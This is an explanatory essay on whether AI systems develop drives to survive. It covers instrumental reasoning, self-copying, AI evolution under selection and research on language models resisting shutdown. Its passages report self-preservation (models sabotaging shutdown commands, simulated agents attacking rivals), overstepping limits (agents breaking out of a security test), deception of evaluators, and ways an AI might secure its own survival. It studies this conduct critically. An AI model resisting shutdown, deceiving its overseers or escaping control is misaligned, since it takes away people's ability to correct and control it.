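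The calculation involves no fear. Nothing in it corresponds to a racing heart or the memory of an earlier escape, though a system might write about such things for other reasons. The lack of fear doesn't necessarily make the system safer, because fear often makes an animal give itself away, and a system without it could wait for months until nobody was watching the off switch.

Training could blur the difference if a model came to value staying switched on for its own sake, much as the agent in the game with chests came to value keys. That would be much closer to an evolved drive than the reasoning Omohundro describes is.

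### An agent that wants to be off

If survival is only a means, an agent should not want to survive when survival doesn't serve its goals. Gallow gives the example of a Sia whose only goal is to die and who gets the chance immediately. Building on this idea, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose making AI systems safer by giving them a single final goal, which is for people to shut them down. If such a system became dangerously capable and escaped its controls, it would use its new abilities to turn itself off. The shutdown would also warn the developers of what the system could do.

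To get work out of an AI whose goal is to be shut down, people would have to control the off switch and offer shutdown in return for finishing a task. The system would then have an instrumental reason to stay on until it finished, since it couldn't otherwise get people to shut it down. It could also try to frighten them into doing so. This would serve its goal better if a threat would lead to shutdown with probability 0.95 and finishing the task would do so with probability 0.9. Goldstein and Robinson consider this danger of manipulation and argue that their proposal can overcome it.

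The exact wording of the goal matters too. A system that wants to be switched off once has achieved its goal as soon as someone does it. If the goal is to stay off forever, the system has a reason to stop people from turning it on again, and it could try to ensure this before it shuts down. It would then have a reason to seek control over the future, even though it does not want to be running then.

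Evolution could hardly produce either agent. A male antechinus dies after mating, but its death is a side effect of its drive to mate. An animal that sought death before breeding would leave no young. Developers face no such limit on the goals they can try to train.

### Copies and successors

An AI could also have instrumental reasons to copy itself. Return to the task that succeeds with probability 0.9 if the system is running and 0.3 if it isn't, and suppose that there is an even chance that someone will stop any given copy. The chances are independent, and one surviving copy is enough. The probability of success is then:

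| Copies running at the start | Chance that at least one survives | Chance that the task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.825 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.8625 |

The second copy adds 0.15, the third 0.075 and the fourth 0.0375. If each extra copy has drawbacks equivalent to losing 0.05, perhaps because it uses computing power or attracts attention, the system should stop at three. Natural selection has no such stopping point, because a variant that leaves four surviving offspring spreads faster than one that leaves three. Some tasks, such as searching a huge library quickly, would justify many more copies of the AI, but the number would still depend on the task.

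Bostrom suggests that if such programs could also swap memories and skills, a population of them might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. Tracking which goals persisted might then be more useful than tracking which programs did.

All this assumes that the goal doesn't refer to the system itself. If a chess program's goal is for good chess to be played, no matter who plays it, a copy of the program would help achieve that goal. But if its goal is to win as many games as possible itself, even a copy with identical code would be a rival, because each program's goal refers to its own wins.

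A successor with different goals is a greater risk. Omohundro describes an agent that loves books until a mutation or an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. It would then work against everything it had wanted. He therefore expects systems to study themselves carefully before changing their own code, though he still expects them to improve themselves.

The law professor Peter Salib draws a different conclusion in his essay *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. People worry that they cannot give a more capable AI the goals they intend, and an AI that tried to build a more capable successor would face the same difficulty. If it cared about its own goals, it might decide not to build one.

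The strength of an AI's reason to build a successor depends on how likely the AI is to achieve its goal alone and how likely the successor is to share that goal. Suppose the AI would succeed alone with probability 0.9, a successor that shared its goal would succeed with probability 0.99, and a successor with altered goals would never achieve the original one. Building the successor then makes sense only if the AI is more than about 91 per cent sure (0.9 ÷ 0.99) that the goal will carry over. An AI with only a 0.3 chance of succeeding alone needs to be just over 30 per cent sure. Systems that are unlikely to succeed alone, or that expect people to replace them anyway, therefore have the most reason to take the risk.

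Salib's argument also applies less to some improvements than to others. Moving the same program to a faster computer doesn't change its goals, while training a new model from scratch might change them completely. And an AI might choose to change some of its goals. Bostrom mentions an agent that adopts the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it and make deals with it.

Organisms have no comparable reason to avoid successors that differ from them. A child receives half of each parent's genes in a new combination and may grow up to want different things. A couple who love farming can raise a daughter who hates it, and the parents' fitness does not suffer if she has children of her own. An AI that copied itself to protect a goal would try to prevent such differences in its copies.

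### Whether the frame problem blocks the reasoning

Heylighen doubts that any system could carry out the reasoning behind instrumental convergence. His objection rests on the *frame problem*, the impossibility of examining everything that might be relevant in a realistically complex world. An AI that makes paperclips and decides to remove every obstacle to its work would have to consider countless possibilities, including hurricanes, rust, termites, blackouts, software bugs and nesting birds. Fixing one problem can also cause another. Replacing wooden beams with metal ones keeps out termites, but metal can rust, and replacing the metal with concrete creates other problems.

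Heylighen concludes that a working intelligence can't derive all its decisions from one overriding goal and needs several values that limit one another. He also thinks that a language model wouldn't propose using human bodies as raw material for paperclips, because it tends to choose steps that people would find plausible.

Omohundro, by contrast, expects capable systems to become more consistent over time because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. Heylighen is more persuasive about present language models, whose answers vary with the context. But even an agent that is inconsistent in some ways has a reason to keep itself running if any of its goals requires future work.

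The frame problem rules out perfect planning, but instrumental reasoning seldom needs it. A chess program protects its queen because its approximate methods show that losing the queen usually leads to defeat. Similarly, the coffee robot only has to compare a future in which it is running with one in which it is off. Heylighen himself describes such methods, including rules of thumb and looking just a few steps ahead, and says that language models avoid the frame problem. A model that can plan a software project this way can also infer that the project will stop if the computer does. A filter for plausible steps would not exclude this inference, since human writing often describes people who prevent others from interrupting their work.

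AI agents already pursue generally useful means without a complete plan. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked another company's systems. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who investigated the incident, said that the agents worked hard to get better internet access partly because it might be useful to the group later. Some also gave up their own computing environments to pass information to the others, which would be odd for agents with a drive to survive.

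Heylighen's objection is stronger against plans to acquire unlimited power than against plans to disable an off switch. A robot that considered seizing a power station to secure its supply of coffee would have to predict how the police, the engineers and other machines would respond, and its predictions might be little better than guesses. It would need to predict very little to disable an off switch on the desk beside it.

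## When AI systems themselves are subject to selection

In *Darwin among the Machines* (1863), the English novelist Samuel Butler applied Charles Darwin's theory of evolution to machines. He predicted that machines would one day rule the world and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to us. He thought the machines would treat us kindly because they would depend on us as we depend on the lower animals.

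A robot might disable its off switch because it has worked out that it can't deliver coffee if it is switched off. Selection could produce the same behaviour without any planning or reasoning, if systems that people found hard to switch off left more successors than other systems did.

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Individuals must differ from one another (*variation*), the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce (*differential fitness*), and offspring must tend to inherit these differences (*heredity*). The conditions don't require genes, or even life. Suppose a company runs two customer-service models, copies the one that closes more complaints onto a thousand more computers, and trains next year's model on that model's conversations. The two models differ, the difference affects how many copies each one has, and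 next year's model picks up some of the copied model's habits. If one of those habits is promising refunds that never arrive, it spreads too. The copied model and its successor belong to a *lineage*, a line of AI systems in which later ones are copied from, trained on or designed by earlier ones.

### The argument from competition

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they will pursue their own interests with little regard for people, whether or not they feel anything.

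He illustrates the argument with a scenario he calls speculative. Companies give AI agents goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, and limits, such as "don't break the law". Some less responsible companies change the limit to "don't get caught breaking the law". Agents with weaker limits have more options, so they do better whenever breaking the law is profitable, and rival companies copy them or lose business. Managers check the agents' work carefully at first but stop after months without an error, because checking costs money. Some agents then make themselves hard to remove by becoming essential to power grids or appealing to people's compassion.

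Hendrycks expects many of these agents to preserve themselves as a means to their goals. Selection could turn this instrumental goal into something closer to a drive. If companies kept copying agents that stayed on, later agents might inherit a tendency to stay on even when they had nothing left to do. Hendrycks thinks a few careful developers could not prevent this, because less altruistic agents would outcompete theirs. But he doesn't think the outcome is inevitable, and he recommends limits on what agents may do and institutions that encourage cooperation.

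The weakest step in the argument is from having more options to leaving more copies. An agent willing to forge invoices has every option an honest agent has, plus forgery. But it leaves more copies only if the people who copy agents don't find out or don't care. A company that discovers the forgery may delete the agent and end up in court, which would give its competitors a reason to choose a different agent.

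Hendrycks also expects AI to evolve very fast, with several generations within minutes and millions or billions in a human lifetime. Present practice is much slower. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, count one cycle of training and deployment as a generation and estimate that it lasts between three months and a year, which would fit 25 to 120 AI generations into one human generation. This is quick compared with mammals, but it gives people time to inspect each generation before they make the next.

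### Selection by breeders

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection but deny that this makes them likely to become selfish. They follow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. Most computer viruses, for example, are a marginal case because they reproduce at different rates but never mutate. AI development is marginal for other reasons. Unlike natural selection, engineers deliberately make large changes at once, take ideas from rival companies and can partly predict what a change will do.

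Like the essay on selective breeding, Boudry and Friederich compare AI development with *domestication*, evolution in which people control which individuals reproduce. Competition among AI systems could favour obedience if customers want obedient systems, just as breeders can favour gentle dogs. A gene for gentleness is "selfish" in the technical sense that it spreads at the expense of other genes, but a dog that carries it is still gentle.

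However, breeders do not always foresee what they are selecting for. People bred bulldogs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. Similarly, an AI company's customers might choose systems that apologise nicely but make just as many mistakes. Domestication therefore gives people a way to prevent selfishness, but how well it works depends on how well they judge the systems they copy.

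Boudry and Friederich make an exception for AI systems that "go feral", meaning that they reproduce without human supervision. Dingoes, which descend from domesticated dogs that went wild in Australia, have to hunt and defend themselves. If very intelligent AI systems had to compete in that way, those best at surviving and eliminating competitors would leave the most copies, and they would resist people who tried to reprogram them or switch them off. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be a grave danger.

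### Whether only self-perpetuating systems last

Jamie Freestone goes further in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that anything that fails to perpetuate itself tends to disappear. He thinks Bostrom has final and instrumental goals the wrong way round. An AI whose job is to make paperclips has to exist before it can make any, so Freestone regards self-perpetuation as the only real goal. In his view, the AI will keep making paperclips only if that helps it last.

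Freestone admits that his claim is tautological. The claim also treats lasting as the same thing as perpetuating oneself. Maize is one of the most widely grown plants in the world, but it can hardly spread its own seeds, because they stay attached to the cob inside a husk. It lasts because farmers plant it. Similarly, a useful AI model can last for years without doing anything to preserve itself, if engineers keep loading it onto new computers.

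He thinks people are safe from rogue AI as long as its tasks have no connection with its own survival and reproduction. But companies already keep the models that do their tasks well and retire the others, so a model's survival does depend on its tasks. For now, people decide which models to keep, as they do with maize. The danger he describes would grow if an AI could secure its own survival directly, for example by earning money and renting computers.

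Freestone sees two ways people could live alongside a much more capable AI if that happened. They could be parasites on it, or they could offer it something it needs in return, as the Hawaiian bobtail squid feeds sugar to glowing bacteria whose light hides its silhouette from predators below. Freestone can't see what people would have to offer.

### AI systems that design their successors

So far, human engineers have done most of the work of designing new models. Harris asks what would happen if AI systems did it themselves. In his model, a program designs successors, which then design their own, forming a branching tree. Biological mutations are small and sometimes reverse, but a successor in this tree can differ completely from its parent, and no line ever returns to an earlier program.

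People still control fitness in the model, because they decide how much computing power each program's successors receive, but they do not control what the successors are like. Harris compares this to running any program, where the program determines its output and people can only decide whether to run that output.

A program's long-term success depends on its descendants' fitness as well as its own. Suppose program A receives enough computing power for three successors, but each of its descendants receives enough for only one. Program B receives enough for one successor, and each of its descendants receives enough for two. After five generations, A has 3 descendants and B has 16. Harris measures long-term success with a *lineage exponent*, the average factor by which a program's descendants multiply in each generation over the long run. It is 1 for A and 2 for B. A descendant's exponent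 cannot be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's exponent already accounts for the fastest-growing line that can come from it.

Harris proves that fitness need not rise over time. In his simplest example, there is a single line of programs, each of which designs one successor less fit than itself. Selection can't prevent the decline because there are no other programs to choose from. A clever program would presumably avoid designing a stupid one, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee this, and a temporary loss of fitness might be a necessary step towards a much better design.

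Fitness does rise if programs can preserve it, a condition Harris calls *locking*. Every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. Harris proves that if fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness approaches the highest value that any program in the tree can reach.

Suppose a program with fitness 2 makes a locked copy 10 per cent of the time, and all its other successors have fitness 1 and never improve. Each unit of the original program then produces 0.2 units of locked copies and 1.8 units of other successors. Ten generations later, the locked copies have doubled ten times to about 205 units, while the others remain at 1.8. The locked copies have grown from 10 per cent of the population to 99 per cent.

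Locked programs most closely resemble organisms that breed true in the model, and under these conditions they eventually take over. They can do this without wanting to reproduce, because people keep giving computing power to whatever scores well and because the programs' successors are just like them.

The result is less reassuring if one bad program could cause a disaster, since a high average does not rule out a rare failure. The proof fails when fitness has no upper limit. A new program might then be so successful that its successors vastly outnumber all the earlier locked copies, and a large share of those successors could be very poor. Harris's programs also cannot communicate, combine their code or adapt to what people do, but real systems might.

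### Selection for deception

Harris then supposes that a program's fitness has two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who judge it. If the two parts add together and evolve independently, selection under locking drives both to their highest reachable values.

For example, suppose the most capable program earns 10 units of computing power for its work, and an equally capable program that also flatters its judges earns 13. The ratio of the flatterer's descendants to the honest program's grows by a factor of 1.3 in each generation, so after ten generations the flatterer has nearly 14 descendants for each one of the honest program's. None of the judges wanted a dishonest system, and a program can gain in this way without intending to deceive anyone.

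Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective measures, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. Programs might still find ways to cheat on the measure, but they would gain nothing by fooling a human judge. This is sensible where such measures exist, but people would still want systems that give good advice, and no automatic test can measure whether advice to a grieving person was kind. Cheating on tests can also lead to deceiving people, as it did in Anthropic's experiment with coding tasks.

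His assumption that capability and deception contribute independently also matters. If judges caught some deceivers and cut off their computing power, deception could lower fitness. Selection would then work against deception, but it would also favour deceivers that were harder to catch.

Eicher (2026) simulated a similar problem in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a test score and a real value to the world. Models that do better on the test leave more copies. Some beliefs score well and do good, some score well and do harm, and others score poorly and make little difference. Selection removes the low-scoring beliefs but can't separate the helpful high-scoring ones from the harmful ones.

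When a tenth of the available beliefs came from the harmful, high-scoring group, about 32 per cent of the beliefs in the final population scored well and did harm. The second figure also counts some beliefs from the other groups, so the two are not strictly comparable. The general pattern is still plausible, since removing the neutral beliefs leaves more room for both good and harmful ones. Eicher found that deception fell significantly only when the tests changed, the evaluators improved and the models mutated. The simulated "beliefs" are pairs of numbers, so the results illustrate how selection can work but do not estimate how deceptive real models will become.

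### Helping people as insurance

Lo and Zhao look for conditions in which selection would favour AI systems that help people. Their answer involves repair, which also gives Freestone an example of something people could offer. Copies of a model share parameters, data centres and suppliers, so one software fault or power failure can stop many of them at once. If people restore only the systems that have been helpful, helpfulness insures a lineage against such failures.

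Selection favours helpfulness only if people direct some benefit specifically to the AI systems that helped. If one lineage helps to cure a disease and people become richer, they may buy more AI of every kind. The helpful lineage's rivals then gain just as much as it does, without having spent resources on the cure.

An invented example shows how helping people can act as insurance. In a normal generation, a system that uses all its resources to copy itself leaves 2 copies, while one that uses some of them to help people leaves 1.5. In one generation out of ten, a shock affects every system. People then restore each helpful system, so it leaves 1 copy, while the systems that only copy themselves leave none.

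Self-directed systems leave more copies on average, 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 each, against 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.45 for helpful ones. But a lineage grows by multiplication, so a purely self-directed lineage, however large, dies out at the first shock because its size is multiplied by zero.

A lineage can do better by mixing the two. Let every system in it have the same inherited probability f of being helpful. In a large lineage, a share f of the systems then helps in any generation. The lineage multiplies by 2 − 0.5f in a normal generation and by f after a shock. Its long-run growth rate is

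0.9 ln(2 − 0.5f) + 0.1 ln f

where the logarithms turn repeated multiplication into a sum. This is largest when a slightly higher f would gain exactly as much in shocks as it lost in normal times:

0.1/f = 0.45/(2 − 0.5f)

which gives f = 0.4. The lineage that selection favours is therefore helpful 40 per cent of the time.

Each lineage in the table starts with one unit of systems and goes through ten generations, one of which is a shock. In the last column, people restore all systems equally, so self-directed systems also leave 1 copy after the shock.

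| Helpful share f | Size if people restore only helpful systems | Size if people restore all systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 512 |
| 0.1 | 41 | 408 |
| 0.4 | 79 | 198 |
| 0.7 | 63 | 91 |
| 1 | 38 | 38 |

If everyone recovers, helping only puts a system at a disadvantage, so the best share falls to zero. Both columns have the same systems and the same shocks, and differ only in how people respond. Butler's claim that dependence on people would make machines kind is therefore incomplete, because the machines in the last column depend on people just as much, yet selection favours the ones that do nothing for people.

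### When the insurance fails

Lo and Zhao derive a general formula for the favoured share when people offer only restoration:

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)a/(2s − 1)

Here p is the probability of a shock, and c is the fraction of its normal copies that a system gives up by helping. People restore a helpful system with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately people direct their help. Finally, a is the number of copies a system can recover by itself after a shock, divided by the number that human restoration adds. The share is 0 if the formula gives a negative number and 1 if it gives a number above 1.

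In the example, p is 0.1 and c is 0.25. With perfect accuracy and no self-recovery, the formula gives a share of 0.1/0.25, or 0.4, as before. If people make the wrong choice 20 per cent of the time, the share drops to 0.1, and at about 24 per cent it reaches zero. Self-recovery also lowers the share. With perfect human accuracy, the share reaches zero once systems can recover about 0.44 copies for each one that people would restore.

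Rarer shocks make the limits stricter. With p at 0.02 and c at 0.10, people can't sustain any helpfulness once AI systems can do about a fifth as much for themselves as people do for them. Self-reliance therefore removes the incentive to be helpful long before the systems can do without people.

Selection might also favour self-reliance in a lineage. In the example, a system that gives up a quarter of its normal copies to help people gains one copy after a shock, a return of 4 for each unit it gives up. If spending the same resources on its own backups returned more than 4, selection would favour backups and the helpful share would drop straight to zero. The system would still give up copies to protect itself against shocks, but it would no longer need people to provide that protection.

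Growth in the number of AI systems can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a limited number of systems and each can recover a little by itself, human help accounts for a smaller share of recoveries as the population grows. This applies to repairs that take time for each system, but not to a software patch that fixes every copy at once.

People might also stop directing their help carefully. Checking which systems deserve restoration takes work, and everyone benefits from helpful AI whether or not they checked. In Lo and Zhao's model, if the benefits are entirely shared, people who check have fewer descendants than those who don't, so the habit eventually dies out. This part of the model is less convincing than the rest, because people do not have to inherit a habit of checking AI systems. A government can pay inspectors from taxes.

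Selection may favour some helpfulness in AI systems, but not enough to keep the human population growing. Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AI activity lowers human population growth, and does so more as AI becomes more common, then ask whether the helpful share is large enough to compensate. In one set of 1,000 simulations, only the timing of the shocks varied. In 52 per cent of them, the helpful share became large enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing. In one of the others, AI grew quickly during an early period with few shocks, and the human population shrank. The shrinking population could restore fewer systems, which made helping people even less worthwhile.

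In this model, AI systems that cannot recover from shocks by themselves could not drive people to extinction, because shocks would reduce the AI population whenever there were too few people to restore it. This dependence is enough to protect people even if the systems are not helpful enough to let the human population grow steadily.

### Punishment and imitation

People can also restrict systems that behave badly, for example by refusing to deploy them. Lo and Zhao find that a stronger penalty does not always produce better behaviour. In their example, evaluators misjudge one system in ten. Real helpfulness reduces the number of copies of a system by 10 per cent, convincingly imitating helpfulness reduces it by 15 per cent, and escaping human control altogether reduces it by 20 per cent.

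In this example, the helpful systems spread fastest when the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of a system's copies. If it removes only 10 per cent, the openly self-directed systems spread fastest. If it removes 90 per cent, the imitators do, because some of the helpful systems receive the heavy penalty by mistake and the imitators never receive it. Better evaluation would raise the upper limit, and so would making imitation harder. As in Harris's model, the imitators need not intend to deceive anyone.

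Good behaviour that people establish through penalties may not survive if people lose control of copying. Suppose helping reduces the number of copies a system leaves by 5 per cent, an AI generation takes about six months, and people give no rewards to offset the loss. After 50 AI generations, or about one human generation, the ratio of helpful to self-directed systems would fall to about 8 per cent of its starting value. Helpful systems could recover if people began to reward them again, but the longer people waited, the longer the recovery would take.

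Lo and Zhao treat all these thresholds as theoretical because nobody has good estimates of the quantities involved. For instance, the kind of shared failure they model has never been recorded, so there are no data on how often it occurs. They tried 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming that AI systems could not recover alone. Selection favoured enough helpfulness for people in only 2.4 per cent of the combinations. The figure rose to 36.4 per cent when people could also reward helpful systems in normal times, with extra resources worth a fifth of a system's usual output. These percentages are shares of the combinations tried, not probabilities, but the comparison suggests that steady rewards would work better than waiting for disasters.

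### What relatedness means for identical copies

Hamilton's rule suggests that exact copies should help one another readily, because at a relatedness of 1, selection favors helping whenever the other copy gains more than the helper loses. Skin cells die by the million without leaving descendants, while egg and sperm cells carry copies of the same genes into the next generation. Similarly, an AI system that stopped so that two other copies could run would leave its lineage better off.

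Relatedness measures how much more alike two individuals are than two random members of the population. If many different models compete for the same computers, two copies of one model have a relatedness of 1. If every computer in the world ran that model, no two systems would be more alike than any other two, and there would be no variation for selection to act on.

Competition between copies can also cancel the benefit of helping one. Suppose a company has room for only a thousand copies of its model. If one copy helps another to multiply, each new copy displaces an existing one, and the lineage gains nothing. Biologists have found the same problem among animals that help relatives but then compete with them for nearby food or space.

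Copies can also diverge after they start running. One might negotiate for a buyer while another negotiates for the seller, each with different instructions and memories. If their developer trained its next model on the records of whichever copy got the better deal, that copy's habits would spread and the other's would not, so two systems with identical parameters would be rivals under selection.

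When systems are alike, their lineage can even lose the spread of risk that makes helpfulness worthwhile. The lineage in the example survives because 40 per cent of its systems happen to be helpful when a shock arrives. Identical copies in similar situations may all do the same thing, so that either all or none of them are helpful. Lo and Zhao consider the extreme case in which all the systems in a lineage act together, and find that selection favours either complete helpfulness or none. With the numbers in the example and perfect human accuracy, it favours none once systems can recover about 0.08 copies for each one that people would restore. The threshold is 0.44 when systems act independently.

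None of this gives AI systems a reason to help people, who are not their relatives. Closely related copies might even cover for one another when a person tried to stop one of them. In Lo and Zhao's model, accurate human rewards take the place of relatedness. Complete helpfulness wins if

(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

where B is the reward that people give in normal times, as a fraction of a system's usual number of copies. This has the same form as Hamilton's rule. If people are right 90 per cent of the time and helping reduces a system's copies by 25 per cent, the reward has to be worth at least 31 per cent.

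### Which conditions hold today

AI models already meet Lewontin's minimal conditions for evolution. They differ, people use some far more than others, and new models inherit parameters, training methods or outputs from older ones. This selection favours whatever makes companies and customers choose a model, such as low cost, accurate code or a pleasant manner. It favours survival behaviour only if that behaviour makes people more likely to keep a model or less able to remove it.

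The conditions for feral evolution are mostly absent. Harris wrote in April 2026 that people still controlled computing resources, and Lo and Zhao say that people retain considerable influence over which systems companies deploy, fund and copy. Researchers have begun to measure whether models can copy themselves without help, but a single successful copy would not be enough for selection. The copies would have to keep finding computers and electricity and passing on their differences for many generations while people tried to stop them.

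Biologists have also begun to ask whether humans and AI might become a single evolutionary unit. Lo and Zhao cite Rainey and Hochberg (2025) and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) on whether the interaction between humans and AI could amount to a *major transition*, a change in which organisms that once reproduced separately come to reproduce as one. For example, the mitochondria in our cells descend from free-living bacteria and can no longer live alone. Dependence between people and AI is still largely one-sided, because AI systems need people to make chips, run power stations and repair data centres, while people can have children without AI.

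Butler relied on this one-sided dependence, which gives people the chance to reward systems that benefit them. They don't always do so. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying customers within days after many users complained. Some of them had found it useful and others had become attached to it. OpenAI had previously withdrawn an update to the same model because it flattered people too much.

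## Survival behaviour in today's language models

Today's language models do not descend from a long line of systems that survived by resisting people. Yet some write that they fear deletion, and in experiments several have sabotaged attempts to shut them down. They may have learned this from human writing.

### How fear of death gets into a model

People write about their fear of death in diaries, novels, prayers and accounts of illness, and pre-training adjusts a model to predict that writing. If a memoir says, "The doctor closed the door and told me I had six weeks. I felt", the next words are much more likely to describe dread than hunger, so training makes the model give dread a higher probability. After enough passages like this, the model can write convincingly as someone afraid to die. It learned to do so from the writing of people shaped by natural selection, without anyone deleting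 models that showed too little fear.

A chatbot can only put this fear into words, but an agent's scaffold carries out the commands that the model writes. A model that continues a story about a threatened computer may therefore take the actions that the computer in the story would take. There are many such stories for it to draw on. In an essay for the website Human Progress, Boudry recalls HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which starts killing a spaceship's crew after it learns that they plan to disconnect it. HAL says "I'm afraid, Dave" as the astronaut Dave Bowman removes its memory.

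On one account, a language model plays whatever character fits the text. Boudry quotes Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who says that a model in a story about a rogue AI will write like a rogue AI, just as it would write romance in a romance novel. Post-training makes one character, the helpful assistant, by far the most common, but a detailed scenario can bring out another. A character can also persist outside the setting where it first appeared, as when the models that learned to cheat or to write insecure code went on to misbehave in unrelated conversations.

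Heylighen argues that the values models learn along with knowledge should be mostly decent, because writers usually write what their readers find acceptable. He thinks the training texts are highly unlikely to include plans for murder or theft, and that models are therefore unlikely to produce them. But crime novels and court records contain many such plans, even if business reports may not. Most readers also approve of wanting to stay alive, so a model that absorbed human values would presumably absorb that one too. Heylighen denies only that it would become a drive, because a model's preferences depend on the prompt. If he is right, survival behaviour should appear and disappear as the prompt's wording changes.

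He also warns that people very easily see feelings in computers. In the 1960s, users of ELIZA, a simple program that turned their statements into questions, grew attached to it and asked to talk to it in private. A model's plea for its life is therefore weak evidence of what motivates it.

Survival behaviour has three possible explanations besides imitation. Training may have given the model a drive to keep running. The model may have reasoned that it can't finish its task if it is shut down. Or its instructions may conflict, so that it isn't clear to the model that it should stop. These explanations can combine, for example when unclear instructions leave a model free to reason that it should finish its task before stopping.

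### A simulated world with food and death

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language-model agents into a world of 900 squares. An agent uses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stays put, gains 50 when it reaches food, and dies when it runs out. It can share energy with its neighbours, kill them to take theirs, or use 150 units to produce an offspring. The prompt contained these rules but no instruction to survive or reproduce.

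In a simulation by Masumori and Ikegami, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced when food was plentiful, and their population came to grow exponentially. The researchers took this as a sign of an intrinsic reproductive drive. But the prompt listed reproduction among the available actions and asked for a choice at every step, so a program that picked actions at random might also have reproduced now and then. The researchers compared the agents' movements with a random walk, but they report no such comparison for reproduction.

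One agent in a related experiment wrote in its memory that it wanted to maintain "colony viability", though nobody had given it a colony. The phrase looks more like the language of ecology textbooks and strategy games than the expression of an urge. It also does not resemble sexual desire or attachment to young, the drives that make animals reproduce.

To test survival behaviour more directly, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials, which shortened its own survival.

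Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 17 per cent but left Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 50 per cent. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may have reflected a genuine survival instinct, since it attacked less when it took the situation for a game. A simpler reading is that the sentence changed the kind of text the model was continuing. The percentages also suggest only six trials in each condition, in which case GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8 per cent of the time.

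In another experiment, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure that lay to the north. When the path was safe, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied. When the path crossed poison that would kill them "soon", their compliance fell to 33 per cent. This drop resembles fear, but an agent that expects to die on the way also has a practical reason not to set out. The agents could also have taken the warning about the poison as an instruction to avoid it.

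GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro walked into the poison every time. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, two of the more capable models, had also never attacked another agent, so they showed hardly any self-preservation in either test. These results fit poorly with Masumori and Ikegami's warning that larger models are more aggressive, and they don't suggest a survival drive that strengthens with ability.

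Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to imitation. They argue that human writing about resources and decisions is full of survival reasoning, which models learn as part of rational behaviour. Their experiment supports this explanation better than it supports a survival drive, because only a character the model was playing "died". The model's parameters were unchanged, and the same model was often playing the surviving agents too.

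### Shutdown during a task

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, began testing what models do when a real command would shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the version with thirteen models. Each model worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to get the next one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials.

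The researchers had given these models tasks to finish and had not told them to allow the shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when they added that compliance mattered even if it interfered with the task, but fell to 2 per cent when they wrote that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

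Researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar but stricter test, in which a model failed if it did anything except continue straight to the shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed in 7 per cent of runs without an instruction to comply and in 84 per cent with one. In most of the remaining failures, the model's written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Gemini passed in all 1,000 runs once the prompt explained that shutdown took priority over the task and how to comply. The same wording worked on o3 and o4-mini. All three models also complied when the prompt said that they would be wiped and replaced by a newer model.

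In the most informative version of the experiment, the shutdown came after the models had submitted their answers, and every model allowed it every time. Like the robot with no parcels left to deliver, they had no task that required them to stay on. A model with a strong survival drive should have resisted here too. The result fits both means-end reasoning and unclear instructions, and both probably contributed to the original resistance, because the original prompt didn't say whether the shutdown or the maths came first. Palisade's researchers also attribute the resistance largely to a push to complete tasks.

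The models could still have had a weak preference for survival that they suppressed because they put instructions first. Grok 4's results are harder to attribute to ambiguity, because it often resisted shutdown even after the prompt made clear which instruction took priority. It may have been unusually fixed on its task. Testing Grok 4 after it had finished the maths would help show whether that was the reason.

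Thorstad gives several reasons not to infer from these tests that future systems would resist shutdown when about to cause a catastrophe. The models did nothing harmful, the study covered a single task, and resistance that persisted despite clear instructions came mainly from one model. He reads most of the results from the other twelve models as evidence against widespread resistance. That reading is fair when operators have written careful instructions in advance. But an operator who notices an agent deleting the wrong files may type only "stop", and o3 and GPT-5 resisted most of the time when they had no instruction about shutdown.

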